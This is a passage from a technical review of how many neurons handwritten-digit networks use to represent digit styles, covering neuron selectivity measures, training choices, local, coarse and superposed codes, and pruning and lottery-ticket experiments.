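Dropout made little difference at the usual levels of 20 to 50 per cent. The large increase came at levels that slow training too much for ordinary use. Gale, Martin and Bowers explain this by comparing how much information each kind of code loses. If 20 per cent of neurons are silent, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information on every step, while a code that uses a single local neuron loses nothing on 80 per cent of steps and everything on the rest.

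Having several copies of a local neuron reduces the risk that dropout silences all of a class's local neurons at once. At 50 per cent dropout, a class with one local neuron loses it on half the training steps, but a class with five copies loses all of them on only about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent dropout, 74 local neurons shared evenly among ten classes would give each class about seven copies, and a class would still lose all seven on nearly half the steps. The rest of the layer must therefore help to identify the class. Dropout may add copies of a few dedicated neurons more than it increases the number of features that have one, so the number of local neurons is weak evidence of how many styles a digit network could represent this way.

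### Training algorithm, batch size and width

Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, studied how ordinary training choices affect MNIST networks. The basic network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and Park trained it three times with each of four algorithms. All four algorithms adjust the weights to reduce the error, but they choose the step size differently. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adagrad takes smaller steps for weights that have already received large corrections, and Adam and Adadelta set the step for each weight from running averages of recent corrections.

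Park averaged the class selectivity index over the hidden neurons. For a neuron with that average index, the last column below gives the ratio of its activity for its best digit to its activity for the others.

| Algorithm | Test accuracy | Average selectivity | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 97.7% | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Adam | 98.1% | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Adadelta | 98.2% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
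| Adagrad | 98.1% | 0.65 | 4.8 |

Networks trained with Adam and Adagrad read digits equally accurately but differed greatly in selectivity. Accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require a particular level of selectivity, and two researchers with the same data and network design could reach different conclusions about single neurons because they used different training algorithms.

Smaller batches (fewer images processed before each adjustment) also raised selectivity with plain gradient descent and Adam. A step size slightly larger than the one that gave the best accuracy raised it too, while a penalty on large weights lowered it. Adding hidden layers raised selectivity with Adam, from 0.39 with one layer to 0.61 with five, but lowered it with Adagrad.

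Park also varied the width of the hidden layer from 64 to 768 neurons. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) reports that in these experiments, doubling the layer from roughly 300 to 600 neurons raised selectivity with Adam and Adagrad and had mixed effects with plain gradient descent. With plain gradient descent, selectivity rose with width when each batch had 50 images but fell when each had one. Park suggests that extra neurons reduce the need for different digits to share neurons, but has no firm explanation for the drop with single-image batches.

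This seems to conflict with Gilboa and Gur-Ari's finding that single neurons became harder to interpret in a wide layer. But their wide layer had 2,048 neurons, well beyond Park's range. They also judged neurons by pictures of what each one detects instead of by averaging its activations, and a neuron can become more selective for 4s without its picture looking any more like a 4.

The rise in selectivity may also partly reflect lower overall activity. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.6 for its best digit and 0.3 for the others, which gives a selectivity index of 0.33. If every activation drops by 0.2, the averages become 0.4 and 0.1 and the index rises to 0.6, although the neuron separates the digits as well as before. Park found that selectivity and sparsity usually rose together, and the Adagrad network had by far the sparsest activations.

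### How common measures overstate selectivity

The problem goes beyond Park's experiment. In 2020, Gale and colleagues compared selectivity measures on AlexNet neurons, including the butterfly neuron, and concluded that two popular measures, the class selectivity index and precision, give misleadingly high scores. Precision is calculated by taking the 60 images that most activate a neuron and finding the share that belong to the same category. Earlier researchers had called a neuron an object detector if this share was above 75 per cent, but precision doesn't take into account any images outside the top 60.

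Gale and colleagues prefer measures that count both kinds of error, such as

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

Both rates depend on the threshold, so informedness is calculated at the threshold that gives the highest value. It can be much lower than the selectivity index. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for one in five 4s and one in fifty other digits, and 0 for everything else. Its average activation is 0.2 for 4s and 0.02 for other digits, so its selectivity index is 0.82. Its informedness is only 0.18, because it misses four-fifths of the 4s. In a test set with 1,000 4s and 9,000 other digits, it would be active for 200 4s and 180 other digits, so someone who guessed "4" whenever it was active would be wrong almost half the time.

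They also examined neurons that other researchers had described as object detectors in two newer photograph networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. These neurons also had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates. None of the neurons they studied was nearly as selective as the letter neurons in the recurrent networks.

The data may partly explain that contrast. The recurrent networks had only 1,000 possible words, and each letter looked identical every time. The AlexNet comparison used more than 700,000 photographs, and a single odd one can disqualify a neuron under the strictest standard. One badly written 4 could likewise disqualify a neuron for closed 4s. The strict gap therefore probably understates how useful a neuron is on real handwriting, and the class index probably overstates it. Martin also found that scores on common measures bunch near the top or bottom of their scales, so these measures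 miss much of the variation between neurons.

### The conditions compared

The table separates local neurons from higher average selectivity, which is a much weaker result.

| Condition | Effect | Network | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or sparser training patterns | More local neurons | One hidden layer, artificial classes | Gale, Martin and Bowers |
| Less consistent features within a class | Fewer, then none | Same | Gale, Martin and Bowers |
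| One output neuron per class | Far fewer local neurons | Same | Gale, Martin and Bowers |
| Wider hidden layer | Number rises to a peak at about 1,000 neurons, then falls | Same | Gale, Martin and Bowers |
| Dropout of 20–50% | Little change | Same | Gale, Martin and Bowers |
| Dropout of 70–90% | More local neurons | Same | Gale, Martin and Bowers |
| One target for all photographs of a person | Some local neurons for people | One hidden layer, faces | Vankov and Bowers |
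| Lists of words from a large vocabulary | Local neurons for letters | Recurrent | Bowers and colleagues |
| More potential for a superposition catastrophe | No increase in highly selective neurons | Recurrent | Martin |
| Dropout | Neurons seem to detect strokes, edges and spots | MNIST autoencoder | Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues |
| Adagrad instead of plain gradient descent | Higher average selectivity | One hidden layer, MNIST | Park |
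| Smaller batches | Higher with plain gradient descent and Adam | Same | Park |
| Wider hidden layer, up to 768 neurons | Higher with Adam and Adagrad, mixed with plain gradient descent | Same | Park |

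## How many neurons does each kind of code need in principle?

Suppose people write each of the ten digits in five styles, so that a network has fifty sub-features to represent. A local code has one neuron for each sub-feature, so it needs fifty. If each neuron is either active (1) or silent (0), a binary code needs only six, because six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, while five have only 32.

Six neurons are enough to give each style its own pattern of activations. But the network also has to compute the digit from those neurons, and each output can only add up their weighted activations. Whether these sums can identify the digit depends on which pattern each style has.

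### Two neurons, four styles

The problem already appears with two styles of 4 and two of 9:

| Style | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Curled 9 | 1 | 0 |

An output for "4" computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b, which should be positive for both 4s and negative for both 9s. The 4s require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The 9s require w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. A separate output for 9 doesn't help, because the network would compare the two scores, and the difference between two weighted sums is another weighted sum.

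This is the exclusive-or problem. Hinton and colleagues credit it to Minsky and Papert and illustrate it with a vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. No single letter distinguishes the words from the non-words, since w, l, i and e each occur in one word and one non-word. Adding a unit for the pair "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem.

Each style in the table can still be read from the two neurons. The sum 1 − a₁ − a₂ is 1 for the open 4, 0 for both 9s and −1 for the closed 4. A researcher could therefore successfully train a classifier to detect open 4s from these two neurons, even though no output could detect 4s in general.

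A better choice of patterns removes the difficulty. If the 4s are 00 and 01 and the 9s are 10 and 11, neuron 1 gives the digit and neuron 2 gives the style. For the full set, seven neurons are enough, because four can label the ten digits and three can label the five styles. If the four digit neurons show 0100 for a 4, the sum a₂ − a₁ − a₃ − a₄ is 1 for every 4 and at most 0 for any other digit. Some arrangements of six neurons might also work, but the method for seven is simple.

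*Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) compares codes of this kind using coloured shapes. One code has a neuron for each colour and a neuron for each shape, and represents a red circle by activating the red and circle neurons together. The equivalent code here has ten digit neurons and five style neurons.

| Code | Neurons | What one weighted sum and a threshold can pick out |
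|---|---|---|
| One neuron per style of each digit | 50 | Any set of styles |
| One per digit, one per style number | 15 | Any set of digits, any set of style numbers, any single style |
| Bits for the digit, bits for the style number | 7 | Any digit, any style number, any single style |
| Bits for the fifty styles together | 6 | Any single style, but a digit only if the patterns suit it |

The local code needs the most neurons and gives the next layer the most freedom in what it computes. It can also mislead researchers. Olah points out that a classifier could find "red" in a layer with one neuron for each coloured shape, although nothing in that layer represents red. Similarly, a classifier could find "4" by adding up five style neurons.

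In the two middle codes, a style neuron may not represent the same feature for every digit. Slant could mean the same thing for all digits, but a closed top is a style of 4 and a crossbar is a style of 7. If both are labelled "style 3", the style 3 neuron responds to two unrelated features, and an observer has to know the digit to interpret its activation.

### Ten outputs or four

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen's main argument for using ten outputs instead of four on-off ones is that the network with ten learns to recognise digits better in practice.

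In the four-output design with ordinary binary numbering, the output for the lowest bit is active for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The hidden layer must put all 25 styles of the odd digits on one side of a boundary and all 25 styles of the even digits on the other. This is easy with fifty local neurons, because the output can add up the 25 neurons for odd digits. It is also easy with the seven-neuron code if the digit neurons use the same binary numbering, but it may be impossible with other codes.

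With ten outputs, the network only has to separate the styles of each digit from the other digits. Converting the answer to binary is then trivial. For example, another neuron can compute the last binary digit by adding up the outputs for the odd digits. The six extra outputs therefore provide no extra information about the digit, but the hidden layer doesn't have to group digits in ways unrelated to their shape. Nielsen acknowledges that a clever learning algorithm might still find weights that make four outputs work.

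### Why precision matters

Real activations can take any value, so in principle two neurons are enough instead of six. The activations of two neurons define a point on a plane, and the fifty styles can be spaced evenly around a circle, with the five styles of each digit side by side. A circle of radius 1 centred at (1, 1) keeps every activation non-negative. Along the direction from the centre to any one style, that style scores higher than all the others, so a threshold can pick it out. A lower threshold along the direction to the middle style of a digit picks out all five of that digit's styles.

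But the neighbouring styles score 0.992, so an error of half a per cent in the activations could confuse them. Hinton and colleagues warn against allowing arbitrary precision because a single activity level could then hold an infinite amount of information. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between features that a weighted sum can barely detect and features that it can read with a small, fixed error. When the gap between a feature being present and absent is small enough, there may be no next layer that can compute a combination such as "A and B". A minimum number of neurons therefore means little unless the allowed error is also specified.

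### Coarse coding

Handwriting varies continuously rather than in five distinct styles. The top of a 4 can be nearly closed, and its stem can lean by any amount. Suppose a layer has to represent both properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every 4 is a point in a square. A local code divides the square into cells and gives each cell a neuron. With 100 neurons, there are ten steps along each side. With k properties and n neurons, the number of steps for each property grows only as the kth root of n.

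Hinton and colleagues showed that larger, overlapping zones do better. They scatter n circular zones of radius r at random and make each neuron active for any point inside its zone. Accuracy, a, is the number of different activity patterns that occur as a point moves a fixed distance. The pattern changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, and the point passes through every zone whose centre lies within r of its path. This gives

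a ∝ n r^(k−1)

With 100 zones of radius 0.1 in the unit square, a path from one side to the other passes through about 20 zones and crosses about 40 edges. Doubling the radius doubles both numbers, so the combination of active neurons becomes more specific even though each neuron becomes less specific. With six properties instead of two, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32.

A distributed code needs fewer neurons because it uses each one more often. A neuron that is active half the time carries one bit of information. A local neuron for one of fifty equally common styles is active 2 per cent of the time and carries 0.14 bits.

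Coarse coding fails when several items are present at once, because different sets of items can then produce the same pattern, as with the dense code in the superposition catastrophe. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, making zones about as wide as the distance between items that occur together. This hardly restricts the zones for properties of the whole digit, because each MNIST image contains one digit. An early layer that has to represent all the digit's strokes at once would need narrower zones.

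Coarse coding also gives similar inputs similar effects on the next layer. That suits properties like slant, but a 4 with a closed top can look very much like a 9, and the network has to give them different labels.

For items that don't lie on a scale, each neuron can stand for a set of items, and the item is whichever one all the active neurons' sets have in common. Hinton and colleagues worked out how often this goes wrong for random sets of words. In digit terms, suppose that each neuron serves w styles and each style activates u neurons. Each neuron supports every digit that has a style in its set, and an output is active only if all u neurons support it. If a wrong digit accounts for a fraction p of the styles, the chance that its output is active anyway is

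f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With ten digits, p is 0.1. If each style activates five neurons and each neuron serves ten styles, fifty styles need 25 neurons, and f is about 9 per cent for each of the nine wrong digits. If each neuron serves five styles, f falls to 0.5 per cent, but the layer needs fifty neurons, as many as an error-free local code. Sharing neurons can save far more of them when each output applies to few items. With p at 0.01, the 25-neuron layer has an f of about five in a million. The formula overestimates f because it assumes random sets and leaves out any fine-tuning of the weights in training.

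### Superposition and rare features

Superposition depends on the same condition as coarse coding, namely that few features occur at once. The standard demonstration is the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They made artificial inputs in which they knew every feature. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the features into a smaller hidden layer h and tries to restore them:

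h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Training reduces the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by how important each feature is.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

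In the pentagon, each feature that is present changes the readings for the others, which is called interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are absent, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The function max(0, x) removes the negative readings, and adding a small negative constant b before applying it can remove the two readings of 0.31. But if features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62.

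Such collisions are uncommon when features are rare. If five independent features are each present half the time, 81 per cent of inputs contain two or more of them, compared with 8 per cent if each is present a tenth of the time. Elhage and colleagues describe the outcome as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. Without the nonlinear function at the output, the interference always outweighs the benefit, and the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

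"Toy Models of Superposition" measures what share of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of equal length, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between the feature's direction and every feature's direction, including its own. Features in opposite pairs get half a dimension each, and features in a pentagon get two fifths. Fifty features would therefore take 25 dimensions in opposite pairs or 20 in pentagons.

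Styles seem well suited to this because two styles of the same digit never appear in the same image. In the toy model, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, so one direction could represent both an open and a closed top. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and when there were too few dimensions for that, the network sometimes merged them into one feature.

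The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinear function, so nothing favours its individual neurons over other directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore added one and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For each level of feature rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the best one.

| How often each feature was present | What the five neurons did |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each stood for one feature |
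| 20–50% | Three stood for one feature each, and two shared three features in a binary code |
| 5–8% | All were polysemantic and together stored eight features |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features had its own pair of neurons |

With fifty equally common styles, each would be present 2 per cent of the time, as in the last row. But the toy features were independent of one another, and the network had to restore all of them, whereas a digit classifier doesn't need to restore the style. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because that would require knowing the model's true features. Researchers still dispute how much trained models use superposition.

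### Storing features and reading them

A layer can store a feature in a form that the next layer cannot easily use. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how the number of neurons must grow, both for storing features and for making them easy to read. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number present at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If a single weighted sum has to read each feature, about k² log m are enough, and the number can't be much lower.

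The k² arises because interference from the features present adds up. If k features are present and the total error must stay below ε, each feature may disturb the reading of another by at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so reducing the overlap by a factor of k takes k² times as many dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that about k log m dimensions suffice for a typical input. This smaller number makes sense because disturbances of opposite sign partly cancel, whereas a worst-case guarantee has to cover inputs where they all have the same sign.

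These formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors, so they say little about a number as small as fifty. A more exact bound helps here. If every feature gives a reading of 1 when present alone, and changes the reading of any other feature by at most δ, the layer needs at least

m / (1 + (m − 1)δ²)

neurons. For fifty features with δ = 0.1, that is 34. With δ = 0.3 it is 10. So clean readings save only about a third of the local code's neurons at this scale, and the large savings come with a much larger number of features or a higher tolerance for error.

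### Computing takes more neurons than storing

A hidden layer also has to produce new features from old ones. For example, it might have to detect when a closed top and a long stem occur together. One neuron can do this by computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The obvious design uses one such neuron for each combination.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how far a network can improve on that when its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. It proves that computing m′ combinations of two features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, and it constructs a network that uses on the order of √m′ × log m′. Storing the results without computing them can take as few as log m′ neurons.

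| Number of features, m′ | Storing: log m′ | Computing, lower bound | Computing, their network | One neuron each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 17 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4,500 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unknown constant factors to 1, so only the contrast between the rows is meaningful. Superposition makes a very large difference for a million features, but perhaps none for fifty.

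The lower bound comes from counting the lists of m′ combinations that a network might have to compute. The same network design must be able to compute any of these lists, depending on its weights, and specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has n² incoming weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least about m′ log m′, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on some inputs.

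Adler and Shavit assume that at most two input features are present at once, and the number of neurons their network needs grows exponentially with the number present. They also treat each feature as strictly true or false, but the closing stroke of a handwritten 4 can be partly present.

Hänni and colleagues use a different design, in which each neuron checks whether at least two features from a random subset are present. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B then gives a good estimate of "A and B". This design computes all the pairs of m features with roughly m^(2/3) neurons, but a later weighted sum has to pick out the pairs that matter, so the neuron count isn't directly comparable with Adler and Shavit's. They also proved that every pair can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, before any training. So if a classifier can read "closed top and long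 stem" from a wide trained layer, that pair may have been readable before training.

### Several neurons for each feature

Adler and Shavit's construction gives each combination a code of several neurons and sends both inputs to all of them. Every neuron in the code computes the same "A and B". Two codes can share neurons, but not too many. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call this feature channel coding in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, and they tested whether ordinary training produces it.

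Their task resembles the problem of accepting several styles of 4. The network had to answer "true" if an input contained both members of any one of eight pairs, much as an image is a 4 if it has all the parts of one style or all the parts of another. It had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. After training, inputs from the same pair had nearly identical weights to every hidden neuron that supported the answer "true". Three of the codes were:

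| Pair of inputs | Hidden neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Neuron 4 responds to four different pairs, so its activation alone can't identify any of them. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but their codes overlap in neurons 0 and 4, so the two inputs together produce some false support for "true". Neuron 3 corrects this because it is active when inputs 3 and 4 occur together and counts against "true". Inputs 3 and 11 have opposite effects on neuron 3 and largely cancel out.

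In larger tests, networks with 32 inputs had to recognise groups of four. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors on the training data began to build up when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. For 64 neurons, n²/log n is several hundred. The constants are unknown and the task is different, but this suggests that training may achieve much less than a careful construction can. A digit network might then need about as many neurons for fifty styles with overlapping codes as with a local code.

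### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The 16-neuron network had twice as many neurons as pairs, so it could have given each pair its own neuron and avoided interference. Its neurons were polysemantic anyway. Adler and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that training is more likely to find overlapping codes because there are so many more of them. There are about 500 million ways to assign eight pairs to different neurons out of 16. If each pair can have any five neurons, there are about 10²⁹ ways, though many of those overlap too much to work.

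Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, and it requires more features than dimensions. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose two neurons both start at 1. A closed top raises both by 1, while a slant raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both features, yet their sum depends only on the closed top and their difference only on the slant. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron, which no rotation can do for five features in two dimensions.

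A neuron may also look polysemantic because observers have no name for what it detects. In the thinned digit network described on LessWrong, a neuron that responded to ink near the bottom edge made sense only to someone who knew how MNIST centres its digits. So a neuron that is active for closed 4s and looped 2s could reflect superposition, a layer that mixes features across neurons despite having enough neurons to give each feature its own, or a single unfamiliar feature that both styles share.

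## How many neurons do digit networks use in practice?

A binary code can represent fifty digit styles with as few as six on-off neurons, while a local code needs fifty. Digit networks usually have hundreds of neurons. A trained network may rely on far more neurons than the task requires, and training may need even more to find a good solution. Gilboa and Gur-Ari's networks, for example, were equally accurate with 20 and 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer.

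The minimum number of neurons also depends on the accuracy required. A network with no hidden neurons, which connects the pixels directly to the ten outputs, classifies about 88 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. The smallest network that Meyes and colleagues tested had 30 hidden neurons and reached 94.6 per cent, and Sanderson's had 32 and reached about 96 per cent. If people write each digit in five styles, one neuron per style would require 50 hidden neurons, more than either of these networks had.

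### Units for prototypes and styles

A designer can give each variant of a digit its own unit instead of leaving the matter to training. In a radial-basis network, each hidden unit stores a prototype image c and compares it with the input x:

a = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − c‖ is the distance between the two images, and σ sets how quickly the activation falls as that distance grows. An exact match gives an activation of 1.

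Researchers tested such a network on MNIST in 1998. It had 1,000 hidden units, 100 for each digit. A clustering procedure sorted the training 4s into 100 groups of similar images, and the average of each group became a prototype. With so many prototypes, open and closed 4s almost certainly had separate ones. The table compares this network with ordinary networks from the same tests.

| Hidden layers | Hidden units | Test error |
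|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12% |
| One, ordinary | 300 | 4.7% |
| One, ordinary | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| One, prototypes | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Two, ordinary | 300 and 100 | 3.05% |
| Two, ordinary | 1,000 and 150 | 2.95% |

With 1,000 units, a layer of prototypes misclassified about 90 fewer images in 10,000 than an ordinary hidden layer. But two ordinary layers made even fewer errors with only 400 neurons in total, so giving each prototype its own unit was not the most efficient use of neurons. More prototypes don't guarantee fewer errors. A method that classified each new image by its closest matches among all 60,000 training images had an error rate of 5.0 per cent.

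The ordinary networks' errors reflect the training methods of the time as well as the number of neurons. Park's networks, trained more than twenty years later, had a single layer of 256 neurons and an error of about 2 per cent.

Straightening and cropping the digit images before training reduced errors far more than adding neurons did. It lowered the 300-neuron network's error rate from 4.7 to 1.6 per cent, whereas using 1,000 neurons on the original images lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. The number of neurons a digit network needs therefore depends on how much the handwriting varies in the images it receives.

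A code with one unit per prototype is also not quite local. If σ is large, a closed 4 activates the units for several similar prototypes, and the network has to combine their outputs. This would be a coarse code, even though each unit has a clear meaning.

In the mid-1990s, Hinton, Revow and Dayan, in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, gave each style a group of units. They used digits from US mail, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels, and built ten small models for each digit, or 100 in all. Each model was an autoencoder that learned to redraw images of one style. The styles had no labels, so the procedure had to find them:

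1. Sort the training images of a digit into ten groups by similarity.
2. For each group, find the average image and the main directions in which its members vary.
3. Move each image to the group whose model redraws it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no image changes group.

The system classified a new digit by redrawing it with all 100 models and choosing the digit whose model reproduced it most closely. The models had 384,000 parameters in total, or 3,840 each, enough for an average image and 14 directions of variation. The full system therefore had roughly 1,400 hidden units. A later system of this type, with one mixture of models per digit, classified 97.8 per cent of its test images correctly.

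This code is local between groups, because closed 4s have their own model, and distributed within a group, because each closed 4 is a combination of about 14 directions. Hinton and colleagues chose ten models for every digit after a coarse search, so ten isn't a measure of how many styles people use. The groups matched styles of writing a 2 much better when the procedure also took into account that small shifts, rotations and changes of size don't matter. Without that information, the groups were noisier and less varied.

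### How much of a trained network is necessary?

Nobody assigns neurons to styles in an ordinary network, so researchers have to find out after training how much of the network is in use. A common method is pruning, which sets weights to zero, usually starting with the smallest. Pruning can remove some of a neuron's connections and leave it working, whereas removing the neuron takes away all of them.

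*The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* tests whether a wider network uses more weights than a narrow one for the same task. The researchers took a common MNIST design with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and varied both widths from a tenth to five times the default. They trained every network to the same error. Then they removed the smallest 2 per cent of the weights in each layer, checked the accuracy on images held back from training, and repeated this until accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. They didn't retrain the network between steps, because they wanted to measure the solution it had learned, not the smallest one possible.

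If the task needed a fixed-size core of weights, that core would make up a smaller share of wider networks. The last column shows the share the researchers expected on this assumption, based on the default network. Each core size is the number of weights in the network multiplied by the average share needed.

| Hidden neurons | Weights | Share needed | Core size | Share expected with a fixed core |
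|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 150 and 50 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
| 300 and 100 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 | 43.3% |
| 600 and 200 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 1,500 and 500 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 | 6.0% |

The core grew about 37-fold from the narrowest network to the widest, while the total number of weights grew 81-fold. The widest network's core was larger than the entire next-widest network. The researchers describe the share of weights needed as largely independent of network size, but it fell from 70.6 to 32.2 per cent as the networks widened. Residual networks trained on colour photographs fit that description better, with a share between 53 and 55 per cent at every width.

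The core also grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. It contained 422 weights per hidden neuron in the narrowest network and between 288 and 318 in all the others. These figures provide no evidence that the extra neurons were mostly unused, although the averages could be the same if a small group of neurons had most of the core's weights and many had none.

As in the removal experiments, average accuracy can hide a loss of accuracy on one style of a digit. If a third of 4s are closed, a pruned network could misread every closed 4 (about 3 per cent of all images) and still stay within the permitted 5 per cent loss. The core may therefore leave out weights that are needed only for one style.

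### Three explanations for the growing core

The researchers considered whether the random starting weights determine the result. About the same proportion of weights start out small at any width, so if those weights stay small and unimportant, the same proportion will be removable after training. To test this, they compared the smallest 40 per cent of weights before training with the smallest 40 per cent afterwards. In the wider MNIST networks, the two sets overlapped less in the first two layers than the researchers expected by chance, so they provisionally rejected this explanation for those networks.

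Their figure of 16 per cent for chance overlap is doubtful, however. It is right if the overlap is a share of all weights (0.4 × 0.4), but such an overlap can't exceed 40 per cent. They report overlaps of nearly 60 per cent for convolutional networks, so they must have calculated the overlap differently. If it is a share of the small weights, chance would be 40 per cent. The overlaps in the MNIST networks would then be even further below chance, so their conclusion for those networks still holds.

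A wide network might also learn a different function that takes more weights to compute. To test this, the researchers recorded which images each network classified correctly and used t-SNE to map the networks by these records. The widest MNIST networks formed a cluster, while the narrowest differed greatly from one another. This is weak evidence that the wide networks learned a different function, because all the networks were more than 90 per cent accurate, so their records could differ on only a few images. The records also show only whether an answer was right, and two networks could both classify a closed 4 correctly in quite different ways.

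The explanation most relevant to sub-features is that neurons in wider networks are more specialised. A narrow network might use one neuron for two kinds of stroke, while a wide one uses a separate neuron, with its own weights, for each. The researchers didn't measure this in their own networks. They relied on Park's experiments, in which selectivity generally rose with width under Adam and Adagrad but not consistently under plain gradient descent, the algorithm they had used for their MNIST networks. They therefore left the question open. They suggested defining features more finely than the digit classes and testing whether neurons respond to several of them, which would be close to a test for styles.

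The growing core is consistent with specialisation, but also with the opposite, where a wide network spreads the same few features over more neurons. Each neuron would then have a smaller part in every feature, and the network would still need more weights in total.

### Far fewer weights are enough after retraining

Pruning with retraining gives a much smaller number. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used the same MNIST design, with 300 and 100 hidden neurons. They trained the network, removed the smallest 20 per cent of the weights in each hidden layer (10 per cent in the output layer), reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained again. They repeated this many times.

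Removing weights at first improved accuracy on test images, by more than 0.3 percentage points when 13.5 per cent of the weights remained. Accuracy returned to its original level at 3.6 per cent, or about 9,600 weights, which is a twelfth of the core that the default network needed without retraining. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different training algorithms and stopping points. But the experiment without retraining allowed a larger loss of accuracy, which should have made its core smaller.

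Frankle and Carbin also started from networks of other widths, and all of them returned to their original accuracy with between about 9,000 and 15,000 weights. So the number of weights the task needs hardly changes with width, but a trained network relies on more weights as it gets wider, and a wide one relies on many more than the task needs.

The small networks were hard to train when the researchers kept the same connections but chose new random starting weights. Accuracy then fell below the original level once about 21 per cent of the weights remained, compared with about 3 per cent for the original starting weights. The researchers call a small network with suitable starting weights a winning ticket. They conjecture, but did not test, that wide networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets. If they are right, many neurons in a wide layer are useful because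 they make successful training more likely, and the number of neurons is a poor guide to how many sub-features the network ends up with.

Pruning removed most of the weights but kept the neurons. Each hidden neuron lost roughly the same proportion of its incoming weights as its layer did. With 3.6 per cent of the weights left, a first-layer neuron would keep about 28 of its 784 incoming weights. The figure of 9,600 remaining weights therefore doesn't measure how many neurons the network needs.

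Outgoing connections were less evenly distributed among neurons. In networks trained with Adam, some neurons kept far more of them than others, and Frankle and Carbin take this as a sign that some features are much more useful than others. A loop detector could affect many digits, for example, so it might need more outgoing connections than a neuron that only detected closed 4s. But Frankle and Carbin don't report what the neurons with many or few connections respond to.

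### Removable and redundant neurons

Labels provide little information compared with the size of these networks. Each label carries 3.3 bits if the ten digits are equally common, so the labels for 55,000 training images carry about 183,000 bits. The widest MNIST network in the pruning experiment had ten weights for each of those bits. Hinton, Revow and Dayan expected this to severely limit the size of classifiers, which was one reason they trained their models to reconstruct images. But wide classifiers usually classify new images at least as well as narrow ones.

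In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways a network can have more neurons than it needs. Prunable neurons can be removed without changing the network's answers much. Redundant neurons have activations that a weighted sum of other neurons' activations in the same layer can reproduce.

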